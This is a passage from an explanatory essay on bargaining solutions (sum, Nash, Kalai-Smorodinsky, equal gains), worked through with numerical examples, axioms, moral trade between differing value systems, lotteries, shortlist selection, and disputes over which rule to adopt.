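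Only the reserve with footpaths and the wooded park are better than the golf course for both Ana and Cleo. The reserve with footpaths gains Ana 2.6 and Cleo 1.4 over that fallback, while the wooded park gains them 0.4 and 1.6. The reserve with footpaths has the larger total gain, the larger product of gains and the larger smallest gain, so the common bargaining rules largely agree on it. They can give different results when people choose from a continuous range.

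### Four rules on one front

Suppose Uma and Vic can divide a budget in any proportion. If Uma's utility is u₁, Vic's utility can be at most u₂ = 100 − u₁²/100. Each person's utility can range from 0 to 100, and both get 0 if they don't agree.

- The sum rule picks the highest total, 100 + u₁ − u₁²/100. An extra point for Uma costs Vic about u₁/50 points, so the total rises until u₁ = 50. Vic then gets 75.
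- Nash's rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the largest product of gains over the fallback, 100u₁ − u₁³/100. The slope of this expression is 100 − 3u₁²/100, which is zero when u₁² = 10,000/3. Uma gets about 57.7 and Vic about 66.7.
- The equal-gains rule requires u₁ = 100 − u₁²/100, or u₁² + 100u₁ − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is about 61.8, which both of them get.
- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both people the same fraction of the most they could gain. Here each could gain at most 100, so it also gives both of them 61.8.

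If we double Vic's scores, the front becomes u₂ = 200 − u₁²/50. An extra point for Uma now takes u₁/25 points from Vic, so the sum rule picks u₁ = 25. The equal-gains rule requires u₁² + 50u₁ − 10,000 = 0, which gives u₁ ≈ 78.1. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still pick the same options as before, since doubling Vic's scores doubles every product and leaves the fractions unchanged.

In the original units, if Vic could get 36 without an agreement, Nash's rule would maximize u₁(u₂ − 36) = 64u₁ − u₁³/100, so u₁² = 6,400/3. Uma would get about 46.2 and Vic about 78.7. Vic would get about 12 points more than he would without the fallback, even though he never uses it.

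| Rule | Original result (Uma, Vic) | Uma's utility after doubling Vic's units | Result if Vic's fallback is 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 50, 75 | 25 | 50, 75 |
| Nash | 57.7, 66.7 | 57.7 | 46.2, 78.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 61.8, 61.8 | 61.8 | 49.4, 75.6 |
| Equal gains | 61.8, 61.8 | 78.1 | 44.3, 80.3 |

Of the four rules, therefore, only the sum and equal-gains rules need a common unit for Uma and Vic. Moulin points out in the textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism* that this also gives people a reason to misreport how much they care. They benefit from exaggerating it under the sum rule and from understating it under equal gains. Nash's rule removes both incentives, but people still benefit from claiming a better fallback than they have.

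### Where Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky part

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived the product rule from four conditions on how two people choose from a convex set of utilities:

- They never choose a result if another would be better for both.
- If the set is symmetrical between them, they gain equally.
- Changing the zero or unit of either person's scale doesn't change the option they choose.
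- If some options disappear but the chosen one remains, they still choose it.

To prove this, we rescale both utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No attainable point can then have a total above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that point and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. So we can enclose the attainable points in a larger, symmetrical set whose highest total is also 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) from this larger set. Since (1, 1) is also attainable, the fourth condition selects it from the attainable set too. The third condition lets us undo the rescaling.

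In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) showed that a different set of conditions also leads to exactly one rule. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that the two rules share the first three conditions and differ on the fourth, which Kalai and Smorodinsky replace with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if new options let Vic get at least as much as before at every level of Uma's utility, and Uma's maximum stays the same, Vic must not end up worse off.

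Nash's rule can break this condition. Suppose Uma and Vic can choose between options worth (0, 100), (75, 75) and (100, 0) to them, or any lottery over these. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both pick (75, 75). Then someone proposes an option worth (100, 70). Nash's rule now picks that option, because the product of its values is 7,000 rather than 5,625, and Vic drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks a lottery with an expected value of about 76.9 for each of them.

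The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule breaks Nash's fourth condition. Suppose we remove every option on the original front that gives Uma more than 80. Neither rule chose any of those options, but removing them lowers Uma's maximum gain, which the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule uses. Her result under that rule falls from 61.8 to 55.4, while Nash's rule still gives her 57.7.

Critics have long disputed the fourth condition. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash himself expressed misgivings about it in 1953. Thomson also notes that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that the lost options might all have favoured one person, which seems to call for some adjustment. *Bargaining and Justice* (1985) also argues against the condition. But a rule that adjusts for lost options gives people a reason to make far-fetched proposals. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Uma does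 better if the list includes options that are wonderful for her, even if Vic would never accept them.

Monotonicity is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because someone can still lose when supply increases. In one of Moulin's examples, Jones and Smith share two goods that they need in different proportions. With 12 units of each good, all four rules give each person 8 points of utility. If they receive 12 more units of the good that Jones uses more heavily, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash rules both give Jones 12 and Smith 6. Monotonicity allows Smith's loss because Jones's maximum has risen too. The sum rule gives Jones 24 and Smith nothing. Only the equal gains rule keeps Smith at 8, by wasting the extra supply.

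| Property | Sum | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's units don't matter | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Losing options that nobody chose doesn't matter | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Monotonicity | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### Is the product of gains fair?

Nash described what two rational people could expect from a bargain, and interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill. Later work by the economist Ariel Rubinstein supports that reading. He modeled two people who take turns making offers and lose a little with each delay. As they become more patient, the deal they reach approaches the one with the largest product.

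Even if Nash's rule accurately predicts how people will divide something, the division may be unfair. Suppose Uma and Vic are sharing 100 euros. Uma values every euro equally, but Vic dislikes risk so much that he values 25 euros for certain as much as a coin toss between 100 and nothing. If his utility is the square root of the money he gets, Nash's rule gives Uma about 67 euros and Vic about 33. A timid person may well settle for less, but an arbitrator would struggle to justify giving him less because he is timid.

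The option a rule picks can also depend on when people apply it. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide what Uma and Vic can share. On heads they can split 10 points however they like, and on tails the only deal gives Uma 10 and Vic 2. If they wait, Nash's rule gives them 5 each on heads, so Uma averages 7.5 and Vic 3.5. If they settle today, the rule gives Vic 9 of the 10 points on heads, so each averages 5.5, and they will disagree about timing because Uma does better by waiting and Vic does better by settling now.

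Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that only the sum rule gives an undominated result while making timing irrelevant. If the timing condition is weakened so that settling early must never lower anyone's average, and Nash's fourth condition is added, only the sum rule and egalitarian rules give an undominated result. Both require comparisons between people, which Nash's rule avoids.

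### Trading one issue for another

Bargaining over several issues together can achieve more than settling each one separately. Suppose Paula and Quinn disagree about a bus route and a street market. Paula gains 9 if she gets her way on the bus route and 2 if she does on the market. Quinn gains 2 for the bus route and 9 for the market. If they toss a coin for each issue, each of them gains 5.5 on average. If Paula decides the bus route and Quinn decides the market, each gains 9.

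Paula and Quinn can't both benefit from a trade if each gains 9 from the bus route and 2 from the market. Their gains then add up to 11 however they divide the issues, so Paula can get more than 5.5 only if Quinn gets less. But a trade can benefit both even if they rank the issues the same way. Suppose Quinn instead gains 6 from the bus route and 5 from the market. Quinn could decide the market and have a 25% chance of deciding the bus route too. Paula would then average 6.75 and Quinn 6.5, both more than 5.5. This trade works because the bus route is worth 4.5 times as much as the market to Paula but only 1.2 times as much to Quinn.

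In Nash's example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under Nash's rule, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. This raises Bill's utility from 12 to 24 and Jack's from 6 to 11. Bill gives up the ball, though it is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, because he gets things he wants more in return.

### How far could people with different moral views trade?

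Suppose people must decide the future of ten regions. Some care only about keeping one particular region wild. Others want to settle as many regions as possible with people who live happy lives, and don't mind which. If a coin toss gave one side control of everything, each side could expect half of what it wants. If they trade instead, the first side can keep its region wild and the second can settle the other nine, so they get 100% and 90% of what they want. If both sides wanted all ten regions and valued each equally, trading couldn't give both more than half.

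The case for optimism is that moral views often resemble the first pair more than the second, because they concern different places, times or kinds of thing. Some people with different views can also share the same resources for now, because they all value goods such as health.

Forethought expects this overlap to shrink as technology improves. A life designed only for pleasure might be uniform bliss with hardly any desires to satisfy, which would not suit people who think well-being means getting what you want. Eventually, pursuing a nearly ideal future on one view may rule out a nearly ideal future on another.

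This choice is less serious if people can divide their resources between the options. How much they lose then depends on whether half the resources achieve half the value. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once estimated the expected value of the future at less than 1% of what it could be, assuming that humanity survives. After considering the arguments about convergence and compromise, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. Even the higher estimate implies that people would probably miss most of the possible value.

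Several things can block a trade even when both sides would benefit. One side may have enough power to take what it wants without trading. Forethought also warns of an early event that fixes the future before later generations can choose. A side that has already received its share may break its promise, as Prude might after Lewd has given up the book. Some people also refuse on principle, because they think an act is wrong wherever it happens and so gain little from an offer to do it elsewhere.

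Threats are a different danger, because bargaining creates a reason to make them. Suppose Vic can credibly threaten to make Uma lose 50 points if they don't agree. Her fallback drops from 0 to −50, and the outcome under Nash's rule moves from (57.7, 66.7) to about (43.4, 81.1). Vic gains more than 14 points without carrying out the threat. If Uma refuses and he carries it out, she loses 50 points and both lose the deal.

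Moral concern can make people easier to threaten. Someone who cares greatly about preventing suffering gives others a reason to threaten to cause it, even people with no interest in suffering themselves. A policy of never giving in removes that reason if others believe it will be kept. People can also agree to set the fallback at what would happen if neither side were trying to influence the other. That would return Uma's fallback to 0, but they would need a way to tell a threat from something Vic wanted to do anyway.

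### Lotteries and taking turns

People who can't agree on a compromise may still agree to toss a coin. Nash allowed that a fair bargain might be a lottery that only one person wins. A coin toss gives both sides the same chance and doesn't require them to compare how much they care.

A lottery can waste a good compromise. If Uma and Vic toss a coin between their favourites, each gets 50 on average, but the sum rule's choice would give Uma 50 and Vic 75. Moulin shows that, with two people, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules always give each person at least half of their maximum gain, which is what they would expect from the coin toss. With n people, both rules guarantee each person at least 1/n of their maximum gain. A lottery is a better idea when the front has a dent, because the alternative may be a compromise that neither side likes much.

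People can also take turns on a schedule instead of leaving the choice to chance. In another of Moulin's examples, Ann and Bob sell different products in a shared shop that they can set up in three ways.

| Use of the shop | Ann's sales ($1,000s) | Bob's sales ($1,000s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's favourite setup all year | 60 | 80 |
| Compromise setup all year | 50 | 110 |
| Bob's favourite setup all year | 30 | 150 |
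| Half a year of each favourite | 45 | 115 |
| Nash's rule | 47.5 | 115 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky rule | 46.2 | 117.7 |

Both rules use the compromise setup for most of the year (7/8 of it under Nash's rule, 21/26 under the other) and Bob's favourite for the rest. Both are better for Ann than alternating between the favourites, and no worse for Bob.

Larger groups of people also have to decide whether options with more supporters get more turns. Moulin imagines colleagues who share a radio and each like exactly one of five stations. The sum rule always plays the most popular station. The equal gains rule plays each station for a fifth of the time, even if one has twenty fans and another has one. Nash's rule gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans, as if everyone controlled the radio for an equal share of the day.

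Which of these seems right depends on what is at stake. If the stations play music, proportional time is an attractive compromise. If each station carries news from a different home town, and everyone needs the news equally, equal time makes more sense. If the five groups were in sinking boats and a rescuer could reach only one, Moulin thinks nobody would hesitate to choose the fullest boat.

Choosing at random can also leave the group worse off overall. Moulin describes three colleagues whose computers need repairs lasting one, four and five hours, and who can't work until their own repair is finished. Doing the short jobs first makes them wait 1, 5 and 10 hours, or 16 in total. A random order gives average waits of 5.5, 7 and 7.5 hours, or 20 in total. The person with the longest job no longer always comes last, but the group loses four more hours of work on average.

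Turn-taking would help little with the town's site. The council could schedule football and birdwatching on different days, but it couldn't switch between sports fields and a closed reserve from year to year, because a habitat takes too long to recover. It would do better to give Ana's side this site and Cleo's side the next one, if both sides trust that there will be another site.

### Showing people a shorter list

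People can also postpone the choice by shortening the list of options and letting someone else, such as a mayor, decide. *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (Boehmer and Wittmann, 2025) compares three ways to pick a fixed number of options from a large Pareto front.

- Uniformity makes the two most similar options on the shortlist as different as possible.
- Coverage makes sure that no omitted option is far from the nearest one on the shortlist.
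- Directed coverage, their own proposal, also looks at each omitted option, but counts only the respects in which it beats the option that stands in for it.

Suppose the mayor wants to see two of the town's four undominated plans. If we measure difference by adding the gaps on wildlife and recreation, the best pair by uniformity is the closed reserve and the sports fields, which differ by 16 points. The mayor would then see no compromise. Four pairs tie for best by coverage. The best pair by directed coverage is the reserve with footpaths and the sports fields. The reserve with footpaths can replace the closed reserve with a loss of only 2 points of wildlife, and the wooded park with a loss of 1 point of recreation.

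Boehmer and Wittmann tested the measures against five conditions, and none met them all.

| Condition | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a listed option never removes it | No | No | Yes |
| Replacing an option with two near-copies doesn't affect the list | Yes | No | No |
| Making a listed extreme option more extreme never removes it | Yes | No | No |
| An option with a clear overall lead is always listed | No | No | Yes |
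| An option far from all the others is always listed | No | Yes | No |

The first condition is the hardest to give up, because without it an architect could get a plan removed from the mayor's list by improving it. The case for the last three depends more on what the list is for.

The choice of measure also matters in practice. Boehmer and Wittmann made shortlists for 19 standard test problems with two or three objectives, keeping 5%, 10% or 25% of the options. Judged by directed coverage, the lists from the other two methods were typically more than 50% worse than the best possible. On six problems about simulated agents performing a task, the directed lists had the highest average scores, but their worst gap in ordinary coverage was about three to five times the smallest possible. The experiments had no human participants, so they didn't test whether any of these lists helps people choose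 well.

Whoever selects the measure therefore has some influence over the result, as the chair did over the order of the votes, and the mayor still has to choose. Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making*, wants software to combine everyone's stated preferences and weights into a single best option, but that helps only people who already accept how it combines them.

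### When people disagree about the rule

Uma and Vic may not agree on any rule. Uma gets 61.8 from equal gains, 57.7 from Nash's rule and 50 from the sum rule, while Vic does best under the sum rule and worst under equal gains. Once they know the front, choosing a rule is the same as choosing an option, so they will disagree about the rule as much as about the option.

People can't settle which rule to use by applying each rule to a list of the three results, because the rules still disagree. The sum rule selects its own result, which has the highest total, and Nash's rule and equal gains also select their own. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gave the same result as equal gains on the full front, but the shorter list changes both people's maximum gains. It now selects a lottery with about a 19% chance of the sum rule's result and an 81% chance of Nash's. Experiments on how people actually bargain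 have also found no consistent support for any of these rules.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests that if people regard several rules as legitimate, everyone should get at least the lowest amount that any of those rules would give them. Uma should then get at least 50 and Vic at least 61.8. This narrows Uma's range from 0–100 to 50–61.8, but doesn't pick one result. If either complains, the other can point to a legitimate rule that would have given the complainer no more.

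For two people, this idea leads back towards the rules that need no common unit. Rachmilevitch considers three rules that compare people directly: the sum, equal gains, and equal losses from each person's maximum. Suppose a method always gives each person at least the lowest amount they would get under these three rules, is unaffected by changes of scale, and doesn't make sudden jumps. It must then give each person at least the lower of their Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky results, so Uma would get between 57.7 and 61.8. With three or more people, equal losses may be impossible, and no method that is unaffected by changes of scale can guarantee everyone at least the lower of their sum and equal-gains results. People may also disagree about which rules are legitimate, and adding an extreme one to the list can make the range as wide as it was before.

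Still, a procedure can be easier to agree on than an option. Continuing to argue often reduces what everyone gains. If a delay would shrink everyone's gains by 15%, Uma would rather accept the sum rule now and get 50 than win the argument for Nash's rule later and get 49. Vic would also rather accept Nash's rule now and get 66.7 than get 64 from the sum rule later. Each would still prefer the other to give way.

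People also find it easier to agree on a rule when they don't know whom it will favour. A council that adopts a rule for the next fifty sites can't tell who will gain from it most often, so its members have more reason to discuss the rule's general properties. Adopting a rule in advance helps less if the same people expect to lose every time. If Cleo's side has a permanent majority, Ana knows she will lose under majority rule, and she may hold out for taking turns.

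People can also disagree about the procedure. Someone who believes that a choice violates a right may refuse to let a vote or a coin toss decide it. People can also dispute who should take part, and what happens if the talks fail, before they discuss any rule. They could look for another procedure to settle those questions, but they might disagree about that one too. In practice, the argument usually stops at a procedure already in force, such as a council's standing orders. Ana can accept a decision made that way because she wants the council to keep working, and still think the council chose the wrong plan.
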